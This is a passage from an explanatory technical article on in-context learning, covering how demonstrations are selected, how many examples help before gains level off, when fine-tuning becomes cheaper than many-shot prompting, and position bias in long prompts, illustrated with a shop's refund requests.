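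A similar example isn't always a useful one. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, therefore measured usefulness directly. For each training question, they retrieved 50 candidate demonstrations with similar answers. They put each candidate in front of the question on its own and recorded the probability that a language model assigned to the correct answer:

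$$s(e) = P(y \mid e, x)$$

Here e is the candidate, x the question and y its correct answer. Rubin and colleagues used the five highest-scoring candidates as good examples and the five lowest-scoring as bad ones. They then trained two small encoders, one for questions and one for demonstrations, so that multiplying their vectors gave a high number for good pairs and a low one for bad. At run time, finding demonstrations for a new question takes only a quick vector search.

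They tested this on MTOP, in which a model must translate requests such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal command language. With random demonstrations, GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, got 7.3% exactly right. It reached 52.9% with demonstrations chosen by BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, 57.0% with the best previous trained retriever and 64.2% with the new one. The large gain from random demonstrations to BM25 makes sense, because the model could hardly guess the names of MTOP's commands and had to find them in the demonstrations.

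Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, use a training signal that is much easier to obtain. Their task is intent classification, which means sorting customers' messages into dozens of categories. They sample pairs of labelled messages and note whether both belong to the same category. They then fit a logistic regression, which weights two features, the overlap in distinctive words and the ratio of the messages' lengths, to estimate the probability that a pair shares a category. For a new message, the regression ranks all stored messages by this probability, and the top five go into the prompt.

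Wang and Jia compared this method with 11 others on four datasets and five models. On Banking77, a dataset of banking questions in 77 categories, the method averaged 86.3%, against 53.6% for random choice and 84.8% for the best of the other methods, which uses reinforcement learning. The learning contributed almost nothing. In a separate test with one model, ranking by word overlap alone scored 91.9% and the full method 92.3%, and the formula's weight for length was close to zero.

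Choosing similar examples has a large advantage over random choice partly because it often puts the correct answer in the prompt. Five random messages include one from the right Banking77 category only about 6% of the time, whereas five similar ones usually do. The shop should expect smaller gains because it has only a few possible decisions, and even a random handful of cases would show most of them.

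### When similar examples repeat each other

Suppose a customer writes: "The kettle I bought with a gift card arrived broken. Please refund my Mastercard." The right reply depends on the rule for gift cards and on the rule for damaged goods. The shop has room for two demonstrations and three candidates, with invented scores for how well each one matches the two parts of the request:

| Past request | Gift card | Damage | Average |
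|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster bought with a gift card, refund wanted on a Visa card | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Blender bought with a gift card, refund wanted on a debit card | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Lamp paid for by credit card, arrived broken | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Selecting by similarity alone picks the toaster and the blender, which illustrate the same rule and don't cover damage. Coverage-based selection scores the set as a whole. For each part of the request, it takes the highest match score among the examples in the set, then averages these scores. The toaster and blender score (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, while the toaster and lamp score (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.90, so the lamp is chosen even though it has the lowest similarity of the three.

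An experiment in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* supports the idea that repeating examples adds little. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-3 a word-completion task with five demonstrations, the same five shown twice, or ten different ones. Using ten different demonstrations improved accuracy, but repeating the five did not.

Diversity-based selection draws demonstrations from a broad range of inputs, which can be a poor substitute for choosing relevant ones. The diversity method in Wang and Jia's comparison averaged 60.5% on Banking77, only seven points above random choice. On CLINC150, it scored 59.3%, compared with 62.2% for random choice, because five examples cannot represent the dataset's 150 categories. In the kettle case, variety helped because both examples were relevant to the request.

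### Choosing whole sets

Rubin and colleagues scored each demonstration alone and left interactions between them to later work. Testing every combination is impractical, since choosing four demonstrations from a pool of 100 past requests gives about 94 million ordered prompts. Three methods from 2026 avoid this exhaustive search in different ways.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, draw sets of examples at random and predict whether each one will work. To collect training data, they run the target model on every training question with many random sets, record how often it succeeds, and use this rate to sort the questions into four levels of difficulty. A small model learns to predict the level from the question alone, and other models, called judges, learn to predict whether a given set will lead to a correct answer. At run time, the system draws random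 sets until the judge for the question's predicted level accepts one or the system reaches a limit. If the question looks hopeless, the system uses a single random set and attaches a warning.

On five classification tasks with Llama 3 8B, the new method averaged 77.6%, compared with 66.4% without demonstrations, 73.3% for a random set and 74.8% for BM25. Two of the three trained selectors in the comparison did worse than a random set, at 72.1% and 71.5%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the new method scored 82.9%, BM25 80.5% and a random set 77.8%.

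The random trials also show how many questions a selector could help with. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with the two middle difficulty levels combined.

| Task | Almost any set works | Depends on the set | Almost no set works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| TREC (type of question) | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
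| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |
| SST-5 (review on a five-step scale) | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |

Most questions fall at one extreme or the other, and on SST-2 a perfect choice among random sets would hardly change the score. The last column may understate how much selection can help in general, because each set contained one random example per label. A set built around the question might work where random ones fail.

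Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models*, choose one set of 50 demonstrations to use for a whole task. They sample many sets, measure the model's error on some test questions with each, and score every demonstration by the average result of the sets that contained it. The 50 demonstrations with the best scores form the prompt. This would normally take a lot of computation, because the computation attention requires grows with the square of the prompt's length. The researchers therefore train state space models to imitate how the transformer processes the demonstrations. These models read a text once, in order, while updating a fixed-size summary. The summary takes the place of 16 tokens in the transformer's memory, and on their tests the outputs differed from those for the full prompt by less than 0.7%.

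With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the selected set scored 95.9% on SST-2, compared with 74.7% for random demonstrations, 88.9% for the most similar ones and 89.9% for BRIDGE. BRIDGE is an earlier method that alternates between choosing and rewriting examples. Over five tasks, the selected set beat BRIDGE by about 6.5 points with roughly a fourteenth of the computation.

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Edit Once*, start with the question's nearest neighbours as examples and allow one change to the set, without rewording any of them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reads the question, the current examples and some alternatives, then keeps the set, deletes one example or replaces one. During training, it receives a reward whenever Llama 3 8B answers correctly after the change. Across three classification tasks and four target models, average accuracy with one example rose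 from 81.2% to 88.1%. With four examples, the average gain, calculated from the same results, was about 3 percentage points.

When the prompt has only one example, the small editor may be doing part of the classification itself, because picking an example with the right label comes close to answering the question. This objection applies less to the tests with four examples. In those tests, the editor gained 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B on TREC, while random edits gained almost nothing. The best possible edit for each question, chosen with knowledge of the answers, would have gained 16.8 points.

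### Larger models and thinking mode

Wang and Jia found that selection mattered most for weak models. On Banking77, their method raised Llama 2 7B from 2.1% with random examples to 81.1%, and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B from 83.9% to 92.3%. On CLINC150, however, GPT-OSS-20B scored higher with random examples (91.6%) than with their method (84.6%). Wang and Jia attribute this to CLINC150's many nearly synonymous categories, such as setting a reminder and setting a timer. They argue that a selector based on shared words fills the prompt with examples from the wrong category, which causes errors in a model that could already tell the categories apart.

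Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, tested newer models in November. They used Jev, a type of model built to give probabilities for decisions, to rate whether each of the nearest candidates would help with a question, then trained a small network to imitate the ratings. With four demonstrations, the better version of their method raised Qwen3 1.7B's average over five tasks to 77.7%, from 73.4% with nearest neighbours. The gain was only 1.8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (84.0% to 85.8%) and 1.0 point for Qwen3.8-Flash (85.6% to 86.6%). With 500 test questions per task, a one-point difference could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues' editor gained somewhat more with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, between 2.4 and 4.4 points, on a version of TREC with 50 categories.

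The small gains show that elaborate selection adds little over choosing the nearest neighbours in capable models. Song and colleagues did not include random demonstrations in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether similarity itself still matters. Adding examples by habit can also reduce accuracy. In their tests, the very small Llama 3.2 1B labelled 89.7% of SST-2 reviews correctly with no demonstrations and 58.8% with the four nearest.

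Thinking mode seems more likely to make good examples unnecessary for some tasks than for others. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small model trained to reason before it answers, still improved from 67.3% to 87.9% on Banking77 when Wang and Jia replaced random examples with selected ones. A model can't work out by reasoning where one bank draws the line between two categories of complaint, but it can work out the steps of a calculation. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Wen and colleagues' edits changed average accuracy by less than a point, and on a set of algebra questions they lowered it by 0.8 points for one model and 1.9 for another. Wen and colleagues suggest that extra computation may help more with such problems than extra examples.

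### Why a selector may fail elsewhere

A selector trained on one model's successes also learns that model's weaknesses. In Wang and colleagues' trials with random sets of examples, almost no set worked for 25.8% of MNLI questions with Llama 3 8B, compared with 9.9% with Qwen2.5 7B. A system tuned to Llama would treat some questions as unanswerable even though Qwen can answer them.

What makes an example relevant also depends on the task. One of Zhang and colleagues' tests asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. Choosing the most similar examples gave 45.5% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for random ones. Two such puzzles can share almost every word but have opposite answers because of one extra flip, so similar wording doesn't reliably show which example will help.

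The pool of candidates can matter too. When Song and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' judge-based method with only 20 candidates, it did worse than choosing nearest neighbours on three of four models. Song and colleagues developed a competing method, and the 20-candidate limit removed much of the variety that random sampling relies on. But Wang and colleagues warn that their judges may become unreliable if the pool or the prompt format changes. When they trained one set of judges on all five tasks together, accuracy on the hardest questions that the judges handled fell from 61.7% to 53.2% with Qwen and from 55.8% to 52.4% with Llama, although some of these groups of questions were small.

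Some of what a selector learns carries over to new models and tasks. Wen and colleagues trained their editor only on feedback from Llama 3 8B, yet it improved on nearest neighbours in 35 of 36 comparisons using Qwen models. Song and colleagues left each task out of training in turn and still beat nearest neighbours on it, by an average of 1.6 points with Llama 3.2 1B and 2.0 with Qwen3 1.7B. That was about half the gain they got when they trained on every task. General knowledge of which examples are relevant seems to transfer much better than the order of four demonstrations did between two sizes of GPT-3. If the shop switched to a new model, it could probably keep its method of finding similar cases, but it would have to retest any tuned order.

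## How many examples help before more stop helping?

The selectors tested so far put between one and 50 examples in a prompt, but current context windows have room for many more. A million-token window could hold the entire Banking77 training set more than three times over, since the set has about 10,000 labelled messages averaging about 27 tokens each. The shop could paste in every refund decision it has on file.

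How many examples help depends mostly on the task. When a model sorts messages into dozens of categories, its accuracy can keep rising past a thousand examples. GPT-5 stopped improving at around 32 examples on invented rules of mathematics, and Llama 3.3 70B did best with four on very hard science questions.

### Gains past a thousand demonstrations

Many-shot prompting became a research subject in 2024, when Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. The model did better on both classification and tasks that require longer answers. Solutions written by a model also helped, and so did problems without answers.

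In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) measured how the accuracy of small open models changed with the number of demonstrations, using randomly chosen demonstrations and five classification tasks. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a version of Llama 2 7B with an 80,000-token window by 36.8 points on average. They defined the levelling-off point as the smallest number of demonstrations that gave 95% of the model's best accuracy. For this model, it was 75 on a task with 6 labels, 500 on tasks with 50 and 68 labels, 750 on Banking77 (77 labels) and 1,000 on CLINC150 (about 150 labels).

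One reason is that a small random set of demonstrations can leave out some labels. If 77 labels are equally common, a set of 100 leaves out any given label 27% of the time, since (76/77)^100 ≈ 0.27. A set of 500 almost never does. Bertsch and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting half the labels. On Banking77, the curve then flattened at 29% of the context window instead of 43%. On some tasks with fewer labels it flattened later than before, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation.

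Large sets also made careful selection less important. On Banking77, retrieving similar examples beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration and by 4.9 points with 1,500. Order mattered less too. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. The exception was sorting by label, which lowered accuracy by 25.7 points with 1,169 CLINC150 demonstrations. A shop that exports its old cases by category should therefore shuffle them before using them as demonstrations.

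Stronger models had less to gain from extra examples. In a test that ran from 50 to 3,000 demonstrations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B improved on CLINC150 at first but levelled off early. After that, they mainly produced fewer nonexistent labels. Listing the valid labels in the prompt would probably prevent these errors with far fewer tokens.

### A benchmark where more examples failed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *LongICLBench*, where they gave each of 15 models one to five examples of every label. The scores below are for one, three and five examples per label.

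| Task | Labels | Prompt length (tokens) | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 2,000–14,000 | 73.5, 82.0, 84.4 | 28.8, 82.2, 70.4 | 60.0, 62.2, 26.0 |
| TacRED (relations in news text) | 41 | 4,000–18,000 | 74.4, 79.5, 84.2 | 72.6, 79.6, 82.3 | 68.7, 35.4, 44.3 |
| DialogRE (relations in TV dialogue) | 36 | 8,000–32,000 | 42.9, 52.0, 57.7 | 29.6, 31.2, 34.3 | 16.8, 15.3, 0 |
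| Discovery (words linking two sentences) | 174 | 10,000–50,000 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 14.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 |

On Discovery, random guessing would score about 0.6%. A much smaller model, BERT, reached 87% after fine-tuning, so the task itself is learnable.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested a 32,000-token version of Llama 2 7B on Banking77, and Li and colleagues found that its score rose from 30.2% to 77.2% as examples were added. Bertsch and colleagues point out that models already did poorly with short prompts on the tasks where scores declined. Scores on Discovery were close to zero at every length. The models apparently never learned that task from the examples, which is a different problem from having too many examples.

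That defence works for GPT-4 Turbo on Discovery, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus lost more than half its accuracy on Banking77 between three and five examples per label, when the prompt filled only a small part of its context window. Some of these declines are specific to particular models. The number of labels doesn't determine the difficulty either. DialogRE has 36 labels and CLINC150 has about 150, but each DialogRE demonstration is a conversation of about 226 tokens with several relations to identify, while a CLINC150 demonstration is one short request.

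### Does the model learn the task or look up similar cases?

With a thousand demonstrations, the model might combine them into a better understanding of the categories, or it might just have a better chance of finding a case like the new one. To separate these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The new question could still attend to everything.

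On Banking77, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the accuracy reached with full attention. Accuracy rose sharply as more blocks of the same size were added. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the model more examples to draw on when answering the question, and very little from long-range connections between examples. Some connections between nearby examples were still necessary, since accuracy was near zero with blocks of fewer than ten.

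Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model mainly retrieves similar examples from its prompt. This is likely, but the attention test alone can't prove it. The attention layer that reproduced a step of gradient descent on parcel prices learned a price per kilogram without needing the examples to attend to one another, because its query combined them all at the end.

More direct evidence comes from Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*. They removed the 10% of demonstrations most similar to each question, then separately the 10% least similar, and compared the scores at seven prompt lengths *l* from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

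$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{\text{score}_l\,(\text{least similar removed})}{\text{score}_l\,(\text{most similar removed})}$$

The sample learning ratio (SLR) is a model's score without the least similar examples divided by its score without the most similar ones. If those scores are 80% and 64% at a given length, the ratio is 1.25, which means the most similar examples contributed more to the score than the least similar ones. A ratio near 1 means that similarity made little difference.

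The ratio was high for classification and close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most puzzles. It stayed high for classification when Zou and colleagues replaced the removed examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels don't fully explain the loss. On Banking77 and CLINC150, the closest 10% of demonstrations alone did almost as well as the full set in long prompts.

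Zou and colleagues call the first group similar-sample learning and the second all-sample learning, which supposedly requires a model to understand the whole set of examples. Adding demonstrations affected the two groups very differently. On similar-sample tasks, Qwen2 72B rose from 36.4 with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations to 77.5 with 64,000, and stayed there at 128,000. On all-sample tasks, it scored 48.0, 48.0 and 48.2 at the same lengths. Llama 3.1 70B went from 53.3 to 54.4 on those tasks, then fell to 18.6.

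The name "all-sample learning" is too strong. A ratio of 1 shows that the similar examples mattered no more than the others, but a model that ignored nearly all its examples would get the same ratio. Zou and colleagues found that on some of these tasks, adding new examples helped little more than repeating old ones. The flat curve for Qwen2 72B also more likely means that the model had little to learn from the examples than that it needed them all.

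### Where the gains level off

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) again used Banking77, this time with Llama 3.1 8B. They report that accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. But 5,390 examples fill the model's 128,000-token window, so the test couldn't show whether more would help. The counts they list also jump from 5 per category to 50, so most of the gain could have come much earlier. That would fit the result for the older Llama 2, which reached 95% of its best accuracy with 750 examples.

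A prompt with 77 demonstrations, the closest one from each category, scored 83.4%, while a prompt with 5,390 random demonstrations, 70 times as many, scored 82.3%. Adding more of the closest demonstrations from each category lowered the score, to 67.4% at 5,390.

Upasani and colleagues attribute the drop to redundancy and argue that large sets need variety. Redundancy can't be the full explanation, because at that size the prompt holds more than half of Banking77's training set, so a set of "similar" examples and a random one must overlap heavily. The order of the examples may also explain part of the drop, since a set gathered category by category could end up with the same labels side by side, which greatly reduced accuracy on CLINC150. Even with random demonstrations, reordering changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points in their tests.

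They also tried smaller numbers of demonstrations on other tasks with Llama 3.3 70B:

| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (extracting information) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE (extracting data from web pages) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
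| GPQA (very hard science) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| WMT16 (English to German) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

The 55-point jump on ARC-Challenge almost certainly came from showing the model what an answer should look like, since four examples can't have taught it school science. Once the model could produce answers in that form, the next 28 examples didn't help. The extraction tasks kept improving slightly, perhaps because new examples covered new kinds of document.

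Performance can level off just as early on tasks with few labels. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, had five small models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with two or three possible answers. A few representative examples worked as well as larger sets or better, though this varied by model and dataset.

The closest test to learning an unfamiliar company rule is in *MatheMagic* (2025), which alters the rules of mathematics and tests whether models can infer the change from examples. With no examples, scores were around 20%. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples, then levelled off. Llama 3 8B improved moderately but dropped sharply after 128 examples, while two very small Qwen models didn't benefit from the examples at all. Models apparently don't always need hundreds of examples to learn something new, at least when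 one compact rule explains them all, but a refund policy with a dozen exceptions would need examples of each one.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports that performance generally starts to fall once examples fill more than a quarter of the context window. But its prompts repeated examples when a dataset ran out of new ones, and Bertsch and colleagues found no significant decline as they filled the window with new examples. A quarter of the window is a reasonable point to start checking for a decline, but it isn't a fixed limit.

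### Worked solutions follow different rules

*Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, still describes many-shot prompting as a way to make models less sensitive to the choice and order of examples. This holds mostly for classification. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also holds when every demonstration includes a worked solution, using up to 128 demonstrations in geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. A geometry solution can be 30 times as long as a Banking77 example, so thousands wouldn't fit in the prompt.

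For models without a thinking mode, adding solutions to the prompt gave unstable results and often lowered accuracy, even for Llama 3.3 70B. Models that reason before answering did better. On geometry, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per question. With thinking switched off, it scored 65.8% with the same 128 demonstrations.

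Chung and colleagues describe the gains in reasoning models as consistent, but their own detailed results are much less tidy:

| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3 14B | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| Number theory | Qwen3 14B | 86.7% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.6% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
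| Detective stories | Qwen3 14B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Detective stories | GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 85.7% |

Only GPT-5.2 on detective stories improved at every step. On geometry, the stronger model gained nothing from eight times as many solutions.

Similarity also stopped being a good guide, as sets of the most similar problems did worse than sets of the least similar. One question was about a right-angled triangle with a line drawn perpendicular to its longest side. The embedding model matched it with a chain of triangles containing 60° angles, in which each answer is half the previous length. The two problems look alike, but the method for one doesn't help solve the other.

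Order became more important as the number of worked solutions grew, the reverse of what happens in classification. Chung and colleagues turned each solution into an embedding and measured how sharply the path from one to the next changed direction. Smoother orders, with gentler turns, tended to give higher accuracy; the correlation between total turning and accuracy was −0.55. Putting 64 geometry solutions in a smoother order raised GPT-5.2's score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but the same procedure with 128 solutions gained only 0.2 points. The best geometry score in these tests, 81.2%, came from 16 solutions in a smooth order.

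Chung and colleagues tested whether models learn methods from the solutions by keeping all the questions and final answers but replacing every solution with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference. With 128, the replacement lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3 14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3 8B. They take the drop as evidence that models absorb the procedures, but the evidence is weak. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, Qwen3 8B still gained 8.1 points with the wrong solutions, compared with 9.4 with the right ones, so most of its improvement came from something else in the prompt.

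Familiar wording may help explain why model-written solutions worked for Agarwal and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B solved 23.6% of the geometry problems when given 16 solutions from the dataset, and 35.6% when given 16 it had written itself, even though all 16 of its own had wrong answers. This also suggests that good examples can still be bad for a particular model. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), adding high-quality demonstrations helped at first, but as the prompt grew, accuracy eventually fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations.

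### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A firm with a thousand labelled cases could train a model on them instead of pasting them into every prompt. Bertsch and colleagues compared the two approaches on equal data, using full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. With relatively few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On CLINC150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most tasks, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. The comparison slightly favoured fine-tuning, because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best version of each trained model.

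Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B. With the same 90,000 tokens of demonstrations, prompting averaged 91% over five tasks and LoRA 83%. On Banking77 the scores were 91% and 81%. LoRA caught up when trained on the full training set, about 10,000 examples instead of 2,400. Both papers tested small models, and these comparisons cover only classification, where looking up a similar case is often enough.

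### When does fine-tuning become cheaper?

Suppose the shop has 1,000 demonstrations of 27.4 tokens each, the Banking77 average in Bertsch and colleagues' data. A new query and its answer take about 27 tokens. With many-shot prompting, the model then processes 27,427 tokens per request, compared with 27 for a fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning avoids processing the demonstrations with every query, but the training also takes compute. Bertsch and colleagues went through their data 30 times. Assume that a token takes three times as much compute in training as in a prompt, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to adjust its weights. Training on 1,000 demonstrations averaging 27.4 tokens then takes as much compute as processing 1,000 × 27.4 × 30 × 3 = 2,466,000 prompt tokens. Without caching, fine-tuning saves 27,400 prompt tokens per query, so it breaks even after 2,466,000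 / 27,400 = 90 queries. The number and length of the demonstrations cancel out, so the break-even point is three times the number of passes through the data.

Caching moves the point a long way. If every request begins with the same demonstrations, the provider can store their keys and values and reuse them. Suppose it charges a tenth of the normal price for stored tokens:

| | Many-shot, no caching | Many-shot, cached | Fine-tuned |
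|---|---|---|---|
| One-time cost (prompt-token equivalents) | 0 | 27,400 | 2,466,000 |
| Cost per query | 27,427 | 2,767 | 27 |
| Queries until fine-tuning is cheaper | 90 | 890 | – |

This comparison assumes the two methods are equally accurate, which they often aren't. On Banking77, LoRA needed about 10,000 examples to match the accuracy of a prompt with 2,400. Training on the larger set raises the break-even point to about 375 queries without caching and 3,700 with it, before counting the work of labelling another 7,600 messages.

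The main expense may be hosting the tuned model rather than computing. At an invented price of $1 per million prompt tokens, the original training run costs $2.47. If the tuned model needs its own server at $48 a day, the shop would have to handle about 17,500 queries a day for the savings over a cached prompt to cover the server. A provider that hosts tuned models at no extra charge would remove this expense.

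A firm that runs its own hardware also has to consider response time and memory. On Xiao and colleagues' machine, a query with 90,000 cached tokens took about 1.3 times as long as a query to a model fine-tuned with LoRA, even though the fine-tuned model's prompt was thousands of times shorter. The stored demonstrations took up 11.1 gigabytes, compared with 0.01 gigabytes for the LoRA weights. Xiao and colleagues' own method stores the demonstrations in blocks and lets each query use the most relevant 30%. With setup time included, this method was still more efficient than fine-tuning after 100,000 requests.

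Ordinary retrieval loses most of this advantage. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) points out that choosing new examples for every question leaves the prompt without a fixed beginning to cache. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines a large cached set that stays the same with a few examples similar to each question. In its tests, this matched or beat the best selection method at as little as a tenth of the cost. The shop could keep a few hundred varied refund cases at the start of every prompt and add the three or four closest ones just before the customer's message.

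## Does it matter where in the prompt a fact stands?

Placing the closest refund cases just before the customer's message has an advantage besides cost, because many models use text near the end of a prompt better than text further up. Position bias is a change in accuracy caused by where material appears rather than by its content, and the lost-in-the-middle effect is one form of it. In 2023, moving a passage to the wrong place could lower a leading model's accuracy by more than 20 points. On a similar but easier test in October 2026, GPT-5.2 lost about two points in English and a very small model lost about seven.

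### The 2023 experiments

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. They put the paragraph into a prompt with 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which are passages that don't help answer the question and may distract from the one that does. A search system picked distractors that resembled the question, and no passage was longer than 100 tokens. Between runs, the researchers changed only the position of the right passage, so any difference in accuracy had to come from that change.

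Accuracy usually followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the right passage was at the very start or end and lowest when it was in the middle. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20 points. Liu and colleagues also tested each model with no documents, so that it had to answer from memory, and with only the right passage.

| Model | No documents | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|
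| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% |

With 20 or 30 documents in the prompt and the answer in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no documents. A larger context window didn't help. When a prompt fitted both the standard and the long-window version of a model, the two versions performed almost identically at each answer position.

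A second task tested only look-up. The prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of long random identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst on pairs in the middle of the list, and the lowest score in the experiment was 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier both before and after the list, every model became nearly perfect. This fits the causal mask, which prevents tokens in the list from attending to a question that comes later. But stating the question twice barely changed the results with Wikipedia passages, so the U-shape there must have another cause.

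Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which are much easier to rule out, raised every model's accuracy but also left the dip in the curve. Shuffling the distractors and telling the model that the order was random did not remove the dip either.

### How large the effect is now

In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) found no dip in accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash. McKinnon hid 20 invented snippets of dialogue at even intervals in the script of the television series *Friends* and asked 26 questions about them, such as which ice cream flavour Monica likes best. With thinking mode off, the model answered all 26 correctly at each of seven prompt lengths, from 13% to 92% of its limit of about a million tokens.

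This is far beyond what the models of 2023 could do, but the test was easy. The questions used much the same words as the hidden facts, and nothing else in the script could be mistaken for the answers. The test also had only 26 questions, so a model that fails on 5% of such questions would still get them all right about a quarter of the time (0.95^26 ≈ 0.26).

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tried to explain why some researchers found the effect and others didn't. They suspected that it depends on how much of the context window a prompt fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window. Their measure of the lost-in-the-middle effect adds up the advantages of the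 two ends:

$$\text{LiMi} = (\text{acc}_{\text{first}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}}) + (\text{acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}})$$

The measure is zero unless accuracy is higher at both ends of the prompt than in the middle. If a model scores 90% at the start, 75% in the middle and 95% at the end, the result is 15 + 20 = 35 points. If accuracy at the start falls to 70%, the measure drops to zero, even though accuracy at the end is still 20 points higher than in the middle.

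In the experiment, the U-shape was clearest when the prompt filled up to half of the window. In longer prompts, accuracy for facts at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for facts at the end held up. In a full window, the lost-in-the-middle effect was gone but a strong position bias remained, and models tended to do best with text at the end, worse with text in the middle and worst with text at the start.

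Veseli and colleagues point out that the tests that found the effect used prompts of up to 6,000 tokens, while one test that did not find it used about 100,000. But their account doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also showed no dip when its window was 13% or 40% full. An easy task can hide a bias, because a model that answers everything correctly will show no difference between positions.

They also asked yes-or-no questions in pairs. If a text states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie, the first question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the second is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which takes a step of reasoning. When a model got the first question wrong, it answered the second correctly 35% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When it got the first right, it answered the second correctly 72% to 82% of the time,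 and the position of the facts mattered much less. Most of the position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come from failing to find the facts.

#### Eight newer models in four languages

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It repeated the 2023 design with 500 questions in each of four languages, placing the right document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th among 20. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with thinking mode off.

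| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
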